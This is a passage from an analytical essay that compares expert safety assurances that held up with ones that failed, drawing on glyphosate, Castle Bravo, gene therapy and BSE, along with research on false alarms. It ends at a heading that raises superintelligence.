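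IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators also consider the doses that people actually receive. That explains only part of their disagreement over glyphosate, because the EPA rejects IARC's conclusion that it probably causes cancer. The EPA gave more weight to unpublished company studies, while IARC relied on published research.

The best evidence on how glyphosate affects people comes from farmers. *The Truth About Glyphosate*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, summarises a study of more than 54,000 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina. In 2018 the study's researchers found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue in most of the lawsuits, but some sign of more acute myeloid leukaemia among the heaviest users. The next year another team pooled several studies and estimated that non-Hodgkin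 lymphoma was 41% more common among the most heavily exposed people. If that is right, heavy use would raise an American's lifetime risk from about 2% to just under 3%. That increase would matter to someone who sprays for a living, but the estimate is weak evidence about the much smaller amounts in food.

A review published in 2000 by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and for years it was one of the most cited reassurances. Emails that emerged in a 2017 lawsuit suggested that Monsanto employees had written much of it. One employee proposed doing the same with a new paper, where the company would do the writing and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak".

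The journal took eight years to act. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, had received no direct complaint until two researchers wrote to him in July 2025. The retraction notice went online that November, and Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) dates the formal retraction to 5 December. Van den Berg's main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the review without being listed as authors. He also objected that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. Nestle (2026) records his further concern that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the review's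 acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's role.

Van den Berg did not find that glyphosate causes cancer. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026) that the journal should reverse the retraction because van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviewers who saw them reached the same conclusion as the retracted paper.

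One of the later reviews they cite is a 2015 paper led by Helmut Greim, who is also one of the 66 signatories. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the paper's publisher is now investigating it too. Its authors stand by it, and the paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as one of them. Regulators also did their own assessments, so there is still a case for glyphosate's safety without the 2000 review. But papers that looked like separate confirmations may have shared a source, and readers had no way to tell.

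The critics have interests as well. One scholar pressing for further retractions has testified for people suing over Roundup. In November 2026 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health released three reviews that linked glyphosate to tumours in animals and, less consistently, to blood cancers in people. Health Nerd (2026) objects in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the reviews contain no new data and show little sign of a link, and notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the agency, has campaigned against glyphosate for years. NIEHS, the institute that carried out the work, says on its *Protocol Development* page that the team had dropped its original plan to give a formal verdict on the strength of the evidence.

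American courts have not settled the scientific question either. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's finding that glyphosate was safe, and the agency withdrew its decision, according to Food Safety Magazine. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in a case brought by John Durnell, who blamed Roundup for his lymphoma. The justices held that people cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning when the EPA has approved the label without one. The ruling gives the EPA's judgment more legal weight without making it more likely to be correct. In November a judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement of Roundup claims, according to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026). The EPA expected to finish its new assessment early in 2027, according to Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026).

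### Who saw the failures coming?

Specialists warned about resistant weeds before they became a serious problem. Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* (1997) reported on a review by the weed scientist Jonathan Gressel, who argued that weeds faced fewer obstacles to evolving glyphosate resistance than people had assumed. Many experts at the time dismissed precautions as unnecessary. Farm extension advisers at Iowa State were also discussing how quickly weeds might adapt, and warned that weeds could escape the spray in other ways. Qualified experts therefore never all accepted Monsanto's assurance, though the company had told the government that university scientists agreed with it.

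Entomologists expected from the beginning that insects would evolve resistance to Bt. Organic farmers, who had long sprayed Bt on their crops, also feared losing it, and the EPA made refuges compulsory. Bruce Tabashnik, who has tracked Bt resistance for decades, told ZME Science that it had "generally evolved slower than most people expected". When glyphosate-tolerant soybeans went on sale, no comparable rule required farmers to vary their weedkillers. The experts who expected no trouble with glyphosate had much less reason to look for ways to prevent it.

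## Where did the same professions give assurances that failed?

The weeds that survived Roundup mostly cost farmers money, but other mistaken assurances led to deaths, including those of asbestos workers and people exposed to radiation under the earliest limits. Three failures are especially useful for comparison because the same professions had also made safety judgments that held up. The laboratory that correctly ruled out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere designed a hydrogen bomb whose fallout sickened people more than 100 miles away. Doctors used recombinant DNA to save children from a deadly immune disease, but the treatment gave some of them leukaemia. British food-safety authorities insisted for ten years that beef was safe, until people began dying of a brain disease they had probably caught from cattle.

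### Why was Castle Bravo so large?

The United States exploded Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, the planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any American nuclear test.

The usual explanation is that Bravo's designers wrongly treated lithium-7 as inert. The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium, in which 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. That fusion releases a fast neutron, which can split more lithium. A fast neutron can also split lithium-7, producing helium, tritium and a slower neutron that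 can go on to split lithium-6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the miscalculation to the lithium fuel, and Ord and colleagues also relied on the lithium-7 explanation.

The lithium-7 reaction is real, but it probably does not explain Bravo's extra yield. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 contributes little to the explosion when it is modeled with modern Los Alamos computer codes. They asked colleagues at Lawrence Livermore to check, and the codes there gave similar results. Outsiders cannot repeat these weapon calculations, so agreement between the two laboratories is the best test available.

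Physicists had hardly studied the lithium-7 reaction before the test. One of the first papers on it, published on the day of the explosion, put the cross section at about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate more than sixfold. The designers had therefore made a mistake about lithium-7, and the story arose because people naturally assumed that this mistake was the cause. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers also misjudged how materials behave at extreme pressures, but they think the real cause may never be known.

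### The fallout forecast

The assurance that failed the islanders at the Castle Bravo nuclear test was the planners' prediction that harmful fallout would not reach the inhabited atolls. The yield surprised the designers, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo*, a history based on the test organisation's records, that eleven days before the test the designers had given 15 megatons as an upper limit and said that safety planning should allow for it.

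They based it largely on one earlier test, the 10.4-megaton Ivy Mike explosion of 1952. Nobody knew how fallout from such a large bomb would behave, so before the test the task force moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Afterwards it found no contamination on Ujelang, and it could account for only about 5% of the bomb's debris. Many of the planners concluded that the mushroom cloud had carried the rest into the stratosphere, where fine particles would stay until they had spread out and lost most of their radioactivity.

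For Bravo, the planners therefore calculated the fallout from a column of debris 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. To be conservative, they counted 12 hours of fallout instead of the usual six, included smaller particles than before, and allowed the debris to spread over a wider angle. None of this helped much, because the dangerous material was in the part of the cloud they had left out. The top of the cloud was far wider than 15 miles and full of pulverised coral, and the larger grains fell quickly.

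At a briefing around midnight before the test, the officers discussed Rongelap, an inhabited atoll east of Bikini. Their most pessimistic forecast had the winds carrying debris towards it, but they decided the atoll was too far away for the fallout to still be dangerous when it arrived.

The fallout reached Rongelap within hours. It looked like snow, and children played in it. Anyone who had stayed on the atoll would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo, enough to cause radiation sickness. Over the next few days, American ships and aircraft evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 American servicemen, from three atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The health effects were serious and long-lasting, and Rongelap became uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. Fallout also sickened all 23 crew members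 of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American bomb programme, told the press that the wind had shifted. The records show that the forecast was off by only about 10 degrees, within the normal error. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even if Bravo had produced only its expected yield, since a 7-megaton test that April made a cloud almost as large. That test gave Rongelap only about 3 roentgens, but the winds were different and the bomb was fired on a barge in deep water, so it threw up much less coral. Some fallout would probably have reached the atolls anyway, but the comparison can't show how much.

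### Who doubted that the debris would stay up?

Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the 1952 clouds, wrote in July 1953 that some of Ivy Mike's fallout might have come from the stratosphere. The planners did not dismiss this, but they treated the question as academic because they thought such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would be fairly harmless by then.

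Plank had written mainly to rebut a suggestion by Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, that hydrogen bombs might set off typhoons. Pate was also one of the strongest believers in stratospheric trapping, and he wanted to relax the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands. His superiors kept the rule and ordered a study of his typhoon theory, which found nothing to support it. They were right on both points, but their fallout calculation still relied on a milder version of his assumption about the stratosphere.

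Merril Eisenbud, who directed the AEC's health and safety laboratory, later recalled a more direct warning. Pierce (2024), in *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, quotes him as saying that the AEC recommended having the means to evacuate people ready, but the military refused because "there would not be any fallout". Eisenbud said that an influential group had insisted that Ivy Mike had produced no fallout. This was a poor reading of the evidence, because if 95% of the debris was missing, the planners knew very little about where it had gone.

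### Gene therapy and leukaemia

Boys with the inherited disease SCID-X1 have almost no working immune system because a fault in one gene stops them from making certain white blood cells. Without treatment, they usually die in infancy. A bone marrow transplant from a closely matched donor often works well, but many have no such donor.

From 1999, doctors in Paris and then London tried to repair the boys' own cells. They took stem cells from each boy's bone marrow, added a working copy of the gene, and put the cells back. To carry the gene, they used a vector made by altering a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. They had disabled it so that it could not spread, but it still inserted itself permanently into the cell's chromosomes. It also kept the virus's enhancer, a stretch of DNA that strongly switches on nearby genes.

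Researchers already knew this might cause cancer. If the virus landed beside a gene that makes cells grow, the enhancer could switch that gene on too. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2* describes the possibility as "widely discussed" before the trials, but nobody had reported a case in a patient. In 1992, three of ten monkeys developed lymphoma after a similar procedure. The virus used on them had been contaminated with a form that could still copy itself, and many researchers thought a properly disabled virus would be much safer.

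Earlier patients had also seemed to do well. *Gene therapy on the move* describes the first approved trial for an inherited immune disease, which treated two children from 1990 without major side effects. But that trial used altered mature white blood cells, whereas the boys received altered stem cells, which keep producing new cells for years. The trial was also too small to rule out a large risk. Even if the treatment had given each child a 30% chance of leukaemia, both would have escaped it about half the time.

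The argument that the virus was unlikely to land in a dangerous place was also weak because a patient may receive millions of altered cells. The human genome is about three billion letters long, so a virus that inserts itself at random has only about one chance in 300,000 of landing in a given stretch of 10,000 letters around a cancer gene. But among 10 million altered cells, about 30 would have the virus in that stretch. The risk then depended on how likely any one of those cells was to become a cancer, which nobody knew.

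The insertions weren't random either, since viruses of this type tend to insert themselves near the start of genes that are already active. One such gene in the boys' stem cells was *LMO2*, which can cause leukaemia when it stays on in developing white blood cells.

Six of the 20 boys in the Paris and London trials developed leukaemia between two and 14 years after treatment, according to *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches*. Five were in Paris and one in London. One of the six died, and the others responded well to chemotherapy. *LMO2 at 25 years* reports that in four cases the virus had inserted itself in or just before *LMO2* and switched it on. In another boy, it had inserted itself near a different cancer gene, *CCND2*.

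The insertion was probably only the first step towards cancer. *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* notes that the London boy's leukaemia cells also had a mutation that promotes growth and had lost a gene that restrains it. Children treated in a similar way for another immune disease had insertions near *LMO2* as well, but for years none of them developed leukaemia. The reason is still unclear, but the repaired cells in boys with SCID-X1 may have multiplied unusually fast to fill an almost empty immune system, which would have given the cells more chances to acquire further mutations.

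The doctors' decision to treat the boys is easier to defend than the estimate of the risk. Eighteen of the 20 survived, most with good immunity, and the disease would have killed nearly all of them without treatment. A family without a matched donor might reasonably have accepted even a 30% risk of a treatable leukaemia. But the parents who agreed to the first treatments could not have known the risk was anywhere near that high.

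### Redesigning the vectors

The leukaemias made safer vectors a priority for the whole field, as the title of one review, *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems*, suggests. Researchers removed the enhancer from the ends of the virus so that the inserted virus would no longer carry it. They then put a weaker switch from a human gene next to the gene they wanted to deliver. They also turned to HIV-based vectors, which are less likely to insert themselves at the start of genes.

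In 2014 doctors reported on nine boys with SCID-X1 who had received a redesigned mouse-virus vector. After one to three years, eight were alive and none had leukaemia. They also had fewer insertions near *LMO2* than the earlier patients. This was more informative than the absence of leukaemia, because some of the original leukaemias had taken much longer than three years to appear.

Newer vectors have not removed the danger altogether. In 2024 researchers reported that seven of 67 boys treated for a different disease, which destroys the brain's white matter, had developed blood cancers. The vector used to treat them was based on HIV and lacked the original enhancer, but its designers had added a strong genetic switch from another virus.

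### What the Southwood report said about beef

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle and had spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle. In 1988 the government asked the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood and three other scientists to assess the danger. None of the four was active in research on the group of diseases that includes BSE, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*.

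Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". They added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

The group relied mainly on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had suffered from for more than two centuries with no sign that people had ever caught it. They thought BSE was probably scrapie that had passed into cattle through their feed, so they expected it to be equally harmless to people. But nobody knew whether the disease had remained harmless to people when it moved into cattle, or whether it had come from sheep at all.

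No human case had yet appeared, but this was very weak evidence of safety because diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to produce symptoms. Vets had identified BSE only three years earlier.

### How the warning disappeared

Over the following years, the government gave the public three messages: there was no evidence that BSE could infect people, BSE was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and beef was safe to eat. The official BSE Inquiry lists them at the start of its conclusions. The second closely follows Southwood's wording but leaves out the warning that came with it. The third goes further than his group had established.

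In May 1990 researchers at Bristol University reported a disease like BSE in a cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the case strongly suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, kept insisting that beef was safe, and that year he fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in public, according to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*.

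The assurance also depended on the government's November 1989 ban on using cattle brain, spinal cord and some other organs in human food, because these were the parts most likely to carry the infection. In 1995 inspectors found that some slaughterhouses were leaving pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that they passed as fit to eat. That December, John Pattison, who chaired the government's scientific advisory committee on BSE, nevertheless wrote of "a high degree of confidence" that the beef in shops was safe. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) agrees with the inquiry that the committee should have advised the government without appearing to support the beef market.

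Three months later, on 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disorder, and had probably caught it from BSE. The new form, called variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain and about 50 elsewhere.

### The inquiry and the early warnings

The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, took nearly three years and reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied. The Independent quoted its finding that most of the people involved "believed, subjectively, that it was not a threat to human health". The inquiry found that ministers and officials had taken some sensible precautions, but often late and without enforcing them properly. They were so anxious to avoid a panic that they kept reassuring people after the evidence had changed. The inquiry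 also criticised both chief medical officers from the period for giving the public too strong an impression that beef was safe.

Their belief made it harder to consider alternatives. A speaker in a parliamentary debate on the inquiry said that officials did not recognise that any other view might be valid (Hansard, 2001). Poor communication between government departments caused further delays.

Some people had objected in time. In June 1988, well over a year before the government's ban, Tim Holt, a young doctor, and a colleague warned in the *British Medical Journal* about the danger of cattle brain in food. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, called in 1990 for the slaughter of infected herds. His warning that Britain might lose a generation of people turned out to be a huge overestimate and made it easier to treat him as an alarmist. But he was right that people could catch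 the disease, which was the most important question.

The Scientist reported that early warnings about BSE went unheeded because nobody could substantiate them, and ministers acted only on established facts. That rule was badly suited to a disease with a long incubation period, because the only direct proof that BSE could infect people was a human case. By the time one appeared, the public had been eating infected beef for years.

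## What separated the judgments that held from those that failed?

Openness and independence, which people usually look for in experts, don't explain why the judgment about the Trinity test held and the one about BSE failed. Southwood's group published its conclusion about BSE and had no obvious stake in selling beef, but it was wrong. The physicists who cleared the Trinity test were right, even though they worked in secret and badly wanted the bomb to succeed.

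This section compares eight judgments feature by feature. Four held up: that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, that colliders would not destroy the Earth, that the laboratory strain K-12 would not cause an epidemic whatever gene it received, and that approved GM food is no riskier than conventional food. Four failed: that fallout from Castle Bravo would not endanger people on the inhabited atolls, that gene therapy was unlikely to cause leukaemia, that BSE was most unlikely to infect people, and that weeds were highly unlikely to become resistant to Roundup.

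| Feature | Judgments that held up | Judgments that failed | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short, complete list of ways to cause harm | Ignition and colliders; recombinant DNA in part | BSE and gene therapy; fallout and weeds in part | Weakly |
| Well-tested theory | Ignition and colliders, with gaps; recombinant DNA and GM food in part | Weeds, where the theory predicted trouble; fallout and gene therapy in part | Weakly |
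| Conservative assumptions with a known margin | Ignition and colliders; recombinant DNA and GM food in part | None; fallout had the assumptions but no known margin | Well |
| A natural analogue | Colliders; recombinant DNA and GM food in part | BSE, but a misleading one | No |
| Small, reversible steps | Recombinant DNA; GM food in part | Gene therapy and weeds in part | Weakly |
| Harm that shows quickly | Ignition; the other three in part | Fallout | Partly |
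| A hazard that does not adapt to the safeguards | Ignition, colliders and GM food; recombinant DNA in part | Fallout and BSE | Partly |
| Independent critics | Colliders, recombinant DNA and GM food | BSE and weeds; fallout and gene therapy in part | No |
| Assessors without a stake | Recombinant DNA and GM food in part | BSE | No |

None of the nine features perfectly separates the judgments that held from those that failed. A known margin comes closest. A list of possible harms is much more useful when experts can also show that something blocks all of them.

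### Confidence, credentials and openness

The experts who were wrong used much the same words as those who were right. Bethe remembered finding ignition "incredibly unlikely", and he was right. Monsanto told the government that university scientists thought resistance "highly unlikely", and Southwood's group called a danger to people "most unlikely", but both judgments turned out to be wrong.

Credentials were no better as a guide. Grace notes that three of Asilomar's five organizers won Nobel Prizes, but so did Watson, Cohen and Lederberg, who voted against the organizers' statement. Most of these people lacked experience with gut bacteria and epidemics, the knowledge that eventually settled the question.

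Openness gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes, as Kent did with the collider limits. But critics of the Southwood report could not get its conclusion changed, even though it was public for seven years before the government admitted that people had probably caught the disease. The ignition calculation was secret and had almost no outside critics before Trinity, but it survived later scrutiny because it contained no serious mistake.

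Nearly all the assessors in both groups had a stake in the answer. Johnson explains that this is common in advanced research because the only people who can judge an experiment's safety are often those who take part in it, directly or indirectly. If interested experts make most safety judgments, they will make most of the good ones and most of the bad ones. Their stake still affects which mistakes to expect. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that assessors with a vested interest typically underestimate risks. One reason is that nobody can identify every hazard, and assessors usually treat the unidentified ones as if they carried no risk.

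### A step that every disaster needs

In all four failures, people had identified the harm beforehand but misjudged how likely it was, so a complete list of hazards would not have been enough. Officers discussed fallout on Rongelap the night before the Bravo test. Researchers had widely discussed the danger that viral vectors might cause cancer. Southwood's group considered human infection, and Monsanto wrote two paragraphs about resistant weeds.

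Most of the successful judgments rested on evidence that a step required by every route to the disaster was blocked. A fire in the atmosphere can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it, whatever started the fire. K-12 bacteria can cause an epidemic only if they persist in people and spread between them, whatever gene they carry. A collider can destroy the Earth only if collisions of that kind can destroy planets or stars, which have survived such collisions from cosmic rays for billions of years. Specialists could examine these steps without listing every possible bomb, gene or exotic particle.

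The failed assurances relied on barriers to harm that nobody had properly tested. Bravo's planners thought the debris would stay in the stratosphere mainly because they hadn't found debris on the ground after an earlier test. Southwood's group thought a barrier protected people from BSE, but their evidence came from a sheep disease.

The safety judgments about gene therapy and Roundup failed for the same reason. The risk from any one cell or weed was tiny, but the total risk across millions of cells or acres was not. The cosmic-ray argument for collider safety is convincing because cosmic rays have already produced far more of these collisions in nature than any collider will, without causing the disaster.

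GM food fits this pattern less well, because no single obstacle blocks every way a new gene might make food harmful. The experts' safety judgment held partly because they claimed less, comparing approved foods only with ordinary ones.

### How large a mistake can an argument survive?

Experts with good theory can still be wrong, as Castle Bravo showed. Its designers understood fusion far better than the physicists of 1942 had, but they badly underestimated one of the reactions in the fuel.

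In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity, Ord compares this failure with the ignition calculation. He traces both to the group that met at Berkeley in 1942 and counts one answer right and one wrong. He concludes that this record was too poor to risk the world on, not that ignition had a 50% chance of happening. He later wrote that before a test that might end humanity, the chance of a major calculation error should be below 1%. Yet the American bomb scientists made such an error in 1954, on a calculation they had spent much longer developing.

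The comparison is a fair warning about overconfidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, modern weapon codes suggest that the overlooked lithium reaction contributed little to Bravo's extra yield, so the best-known part of the story may be wrong, although the yield forecast certainly was. Second, the comparison ignores the size of the errors. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020), a blog review of Ord's book, remembered the ignition study as having a safety margin of about ten million and asked how wrong the lithium estimate had been. Only an enormous error would exceed a margin that large.

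Bravo released 2.5 times the expected energy. If the ignition report had underestimated the energy from nitrogen fusion by the same factor, its lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.6, and ordinary X-ray losses would not have been enough to put out the fire at the worst temperature. One of the two arguments would therefore have failed. The other would have been barely weakened, because Trinity would still have been more than a million times too weak to heat the necessary volume of air.

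The conclusion had not changed since 1945, but one of its main supports had become much weaker as bombs grew more powerful. In the report's less favourable case, where heating a much smaller ball of air might be enough, Trinity released less than 1/2,000 of the necessary energy, while Bravo released about a quarter to a third of it.

Conservative assumptions help only if they apply to the quantity that turns out to matter. Bravo's planners exaggerated several features of the fallout but left out the part of the cloud that posed most of the danger. Their forecast looked cautious, but nobody could say how wrong it might be.

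Scientists also use "conservative" in two opposite senses. Ord gives the example of Leo Szilard, who tried to persuade Fermi in 1939 to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. The ignition report was conservative in Szilard's sense, because it exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was doubtful. Southwood's group was conservative in Fermi's sense when it expected a new cattle disease to behave like a familiar sheep disease.

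### Comparisons that misled

Persuasive natural analogues existed for both the judgments that held and those that failed, so they are a poor way to tell the two groups apart. Scrapie had appeared harmless to people, and that record was longer and more direct than anything the defenders of recombinant DNA could offer. According to Grace, the scientists at Asilomar did not yet know that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the best-known analogue for recombinant DNA became available only after they had made their judgment.

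The comparison with sheep made BSE look safer than it was, but bad comparisons can also cause false alarms. In 1977 the US government required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Hansen and Tickner report that the mechanism appears to be irrelevant to people, and that nobody could have known this at the time.

The collider argument held up better because physicists looked for flaws in the comparison with cosmic rays before relying on it. When they saw that cosmic rays and colliders make particles of different speeds, they looked for natural cases without that flaw. Nobody did the equivalent for scrapie, which would have meant finding out whether the disease could infect new species after passing through cattle.

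### Hazards that adapt

Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way after a thousand nuclear tests as they did before the first, whereas weed populations change under repeated spraying, which favours resistant plants.

Natural selection is among the best-tested ideas in biology, and weed scientists such as Gressel used it to predict that weeds would evolve resistance to glyphosate. Monsanto's scientists gave more weight to the herbicide's clean record and to laboratory results. A safety judgment can fail even when a well-tested theory is available, if the assessors prefer more convenient evidence.

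Experts can sometimes be right to call an adapting hazard safe, because the direction of selection matters more than its speed. Bacteria evolve much faster than weeds, but natural selection made recombinant K-12 safer. Most foreign genes were only a burden to K-12, so altered bacteria usually lost out to unaltered ones. Grace reports that Bernard Davis, a microbiologist who thought the fears exaggerated, argued from selection in this way during the original debate. In weeds, by contrast, a gene that helps a plant survive spraying also helps it spread.

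Bt crops are a harder test because the insects that eat them were certain to evolve towards resistance. The judgment that the crops could stay useful has still held up fairly well where farmers planted refuges of non-Bt plants. Regulators there had considered how the insects would respond to the crop and planned for it. A safety judgment about a hazard that adapts has to account for that adaptation, and it needs new evidence as the hazard changes.

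### Finding mistakes while they are cheap

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing options that are cheap to correct, and then looking hard for mistakes.

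Resistant weeds fit Collingridge's account closely, since farmers had reorganized their work around Roundup before the spray began to fail. BSE fits it less well, because doctors warned about cattle brain in food in 1988, when banning it would have been fairly cheap. Collingridge's dilemma can become an excuse for ignoring such warnings.

His advice helps explain why some failures did more damage than others. The mistake about gene therapy could harm only the 20 boys in the Paris and London trials, who stood to gain from the treatment, whereas the mistake about BSE exposed beef eaters across a whole country. Small steps limited the harm from the doctors' mistake, though they did not make the doctors' estimate more accurate.

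Small steps work only if the harm appears before people take the next one. The boys' leukaemias took two to 14 years to appear, so a doctor who waited a year between patients would have learned little. Some harms also appear only at a large scale. Ord and colleagues mention a standard search routine in Java that people used for nine years before anyone found a bug affecting only very large lists. A field trial could miss resistant weeds for the same reason. If one weed in 100 million carries the mutation and one weed grows on each square metre, a one-hectare trial has only about one chance in 10,000 of containing a resistant plant.

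No trial could have safely tested the fears about atmospheric ignition or particle colliders, because if those fears had been right, the first attempt might have killed everyone. Collingridge's advice doesn't help in such cases, where the safety argument has to be right before anyone starts.

Precautions can be hard to reverse too. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but some officials thought that distributing it would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner record that about 40 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare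 nerve disorder, affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Storing the vaccine would have been easier to reverse, though the delay might have led to many deaths if the epidemic had come.

### What studies of false alarms have found

Hansen and Tickner wrote their study for the European Environment Agency, which wanted to know how often governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk was absent. Only four cases met both conditions: swine flu, saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

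Hansen and Tickner classed 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as unsettled. In another 11, no government had acted. In the remaining 13, critics had looked at only part of the danger, or the precaution had created a risk of its own. Hansen and Tickner concluded that governments have little reason to fear false alarms.

Their study is useful evidence against the assumption that most warnings are hysteria. Of the 32 cases it treats as settled, 28 were real risks, even though the list came from people complaining about false alarms. But its definition of a false alarm excludes many of the alarms that matter here. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism does not count, because no government restricted the vaccine, and fears about igniting the atmosphere would be excluded for the same reason. Recombinant DNA is not among the 88 cases, though it seems to meet the definition, since NIH imposed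 rules and later evidence removed most of the reason for them.

Some of the classifications are also debatable, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge. They list genetically modified organisms as unsettled, which is reasonable for the whole category but less so for the approved foods. They list BSE as unsettled too, although it had already killed people.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. That makes 42% of the warnings false alarms, compared with less than 5% of Hansen and Tickner's cases. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them.

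Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell which warnings were right. Warnings were right more often when they came from normal research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from a government agency or a campaign group, and when they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These signs are useful but have exceptions. Teller and Berg were established scientists who raised their alarms in the course of their own research, and the disasters they feared did not happen. Mazur points to Rachel Carson, who warned about the insecticide DDT as a writer and a citizen rather than as a research scientist.

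A large advantage of Mazur's method is that he could not choose cases by their outcomes. He took them from a list of controversies that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977, when the truth about many of them was still uncertain.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* has the opposite problem, because all its case studies are failures to act on an early warning. It draws advice for policymakers from these cases, which cover 1896 to 2000. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Studying only failures can show what they have in common, but not whether the successes had the same faults. Assessors with a stake in the outcome would look like a leading cause of disaster in such a collection, but they were just as common among the people who cleared the bomb and the colliders.

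### Why the cases give no failure rate

The comparison deliberately includes four judgments that held and four that failed, so it cannot show how often expert assurances fail in general. Historians write about disasters and famous fears, but seldom about the thousands of undisputed routine approvals that caused no trouble, or the dangerous projects that experts quietly stopped. Estimating the failure rate would require counting all of these cases.

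Ord's two fusion calculations have the same limitation. Even if they were a random sample, one error in two attempts would be statistically compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

Comparing nine features across eight cases also makes it easy to find patterns that are only luck. If each feature were present or absent at random, the chance that at least one of the nine would sort seven or more cases correctly would be better than one in four. Marking some features as present "in part" makes it even easier to fit them to the outcomes. The cases also overlap, because one success and one failure came from Los Alamos and three of the eight cases involve moving genes.

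Scrapie was the closest comparison available for BSE in 1989, and hindsight makes it look misleading now that people have died of BSE. The blocked-step rule also benefits from hindsight, because anyone who works out a rule after seeing the answers will find that it fits them. A fairer test is to apply the rule to an open question, such as whether mirror-image bacteria would be safe. Nobody has shown that such bacteria would be unable to feed, survive in the body or spread, so by this rule it would be premature to call them safe. If someone makes them and they prove harmless, the warning will have been needless.

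The group of successes is provisional too. A slow harm from GM food might still appear, although the evidence makes a large one unlikely. Some assurances also hold up through luck rather than good judgment. Bayesian Investor repeats an example from Ord's book, that the Apollo programme's precautions were inadequate to keep lunar microbes from contaminating the Earth. The Moon turned out to have no microbes, so judging only by results would count those precautions as a success.

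## Does superintelligence resemble either group?

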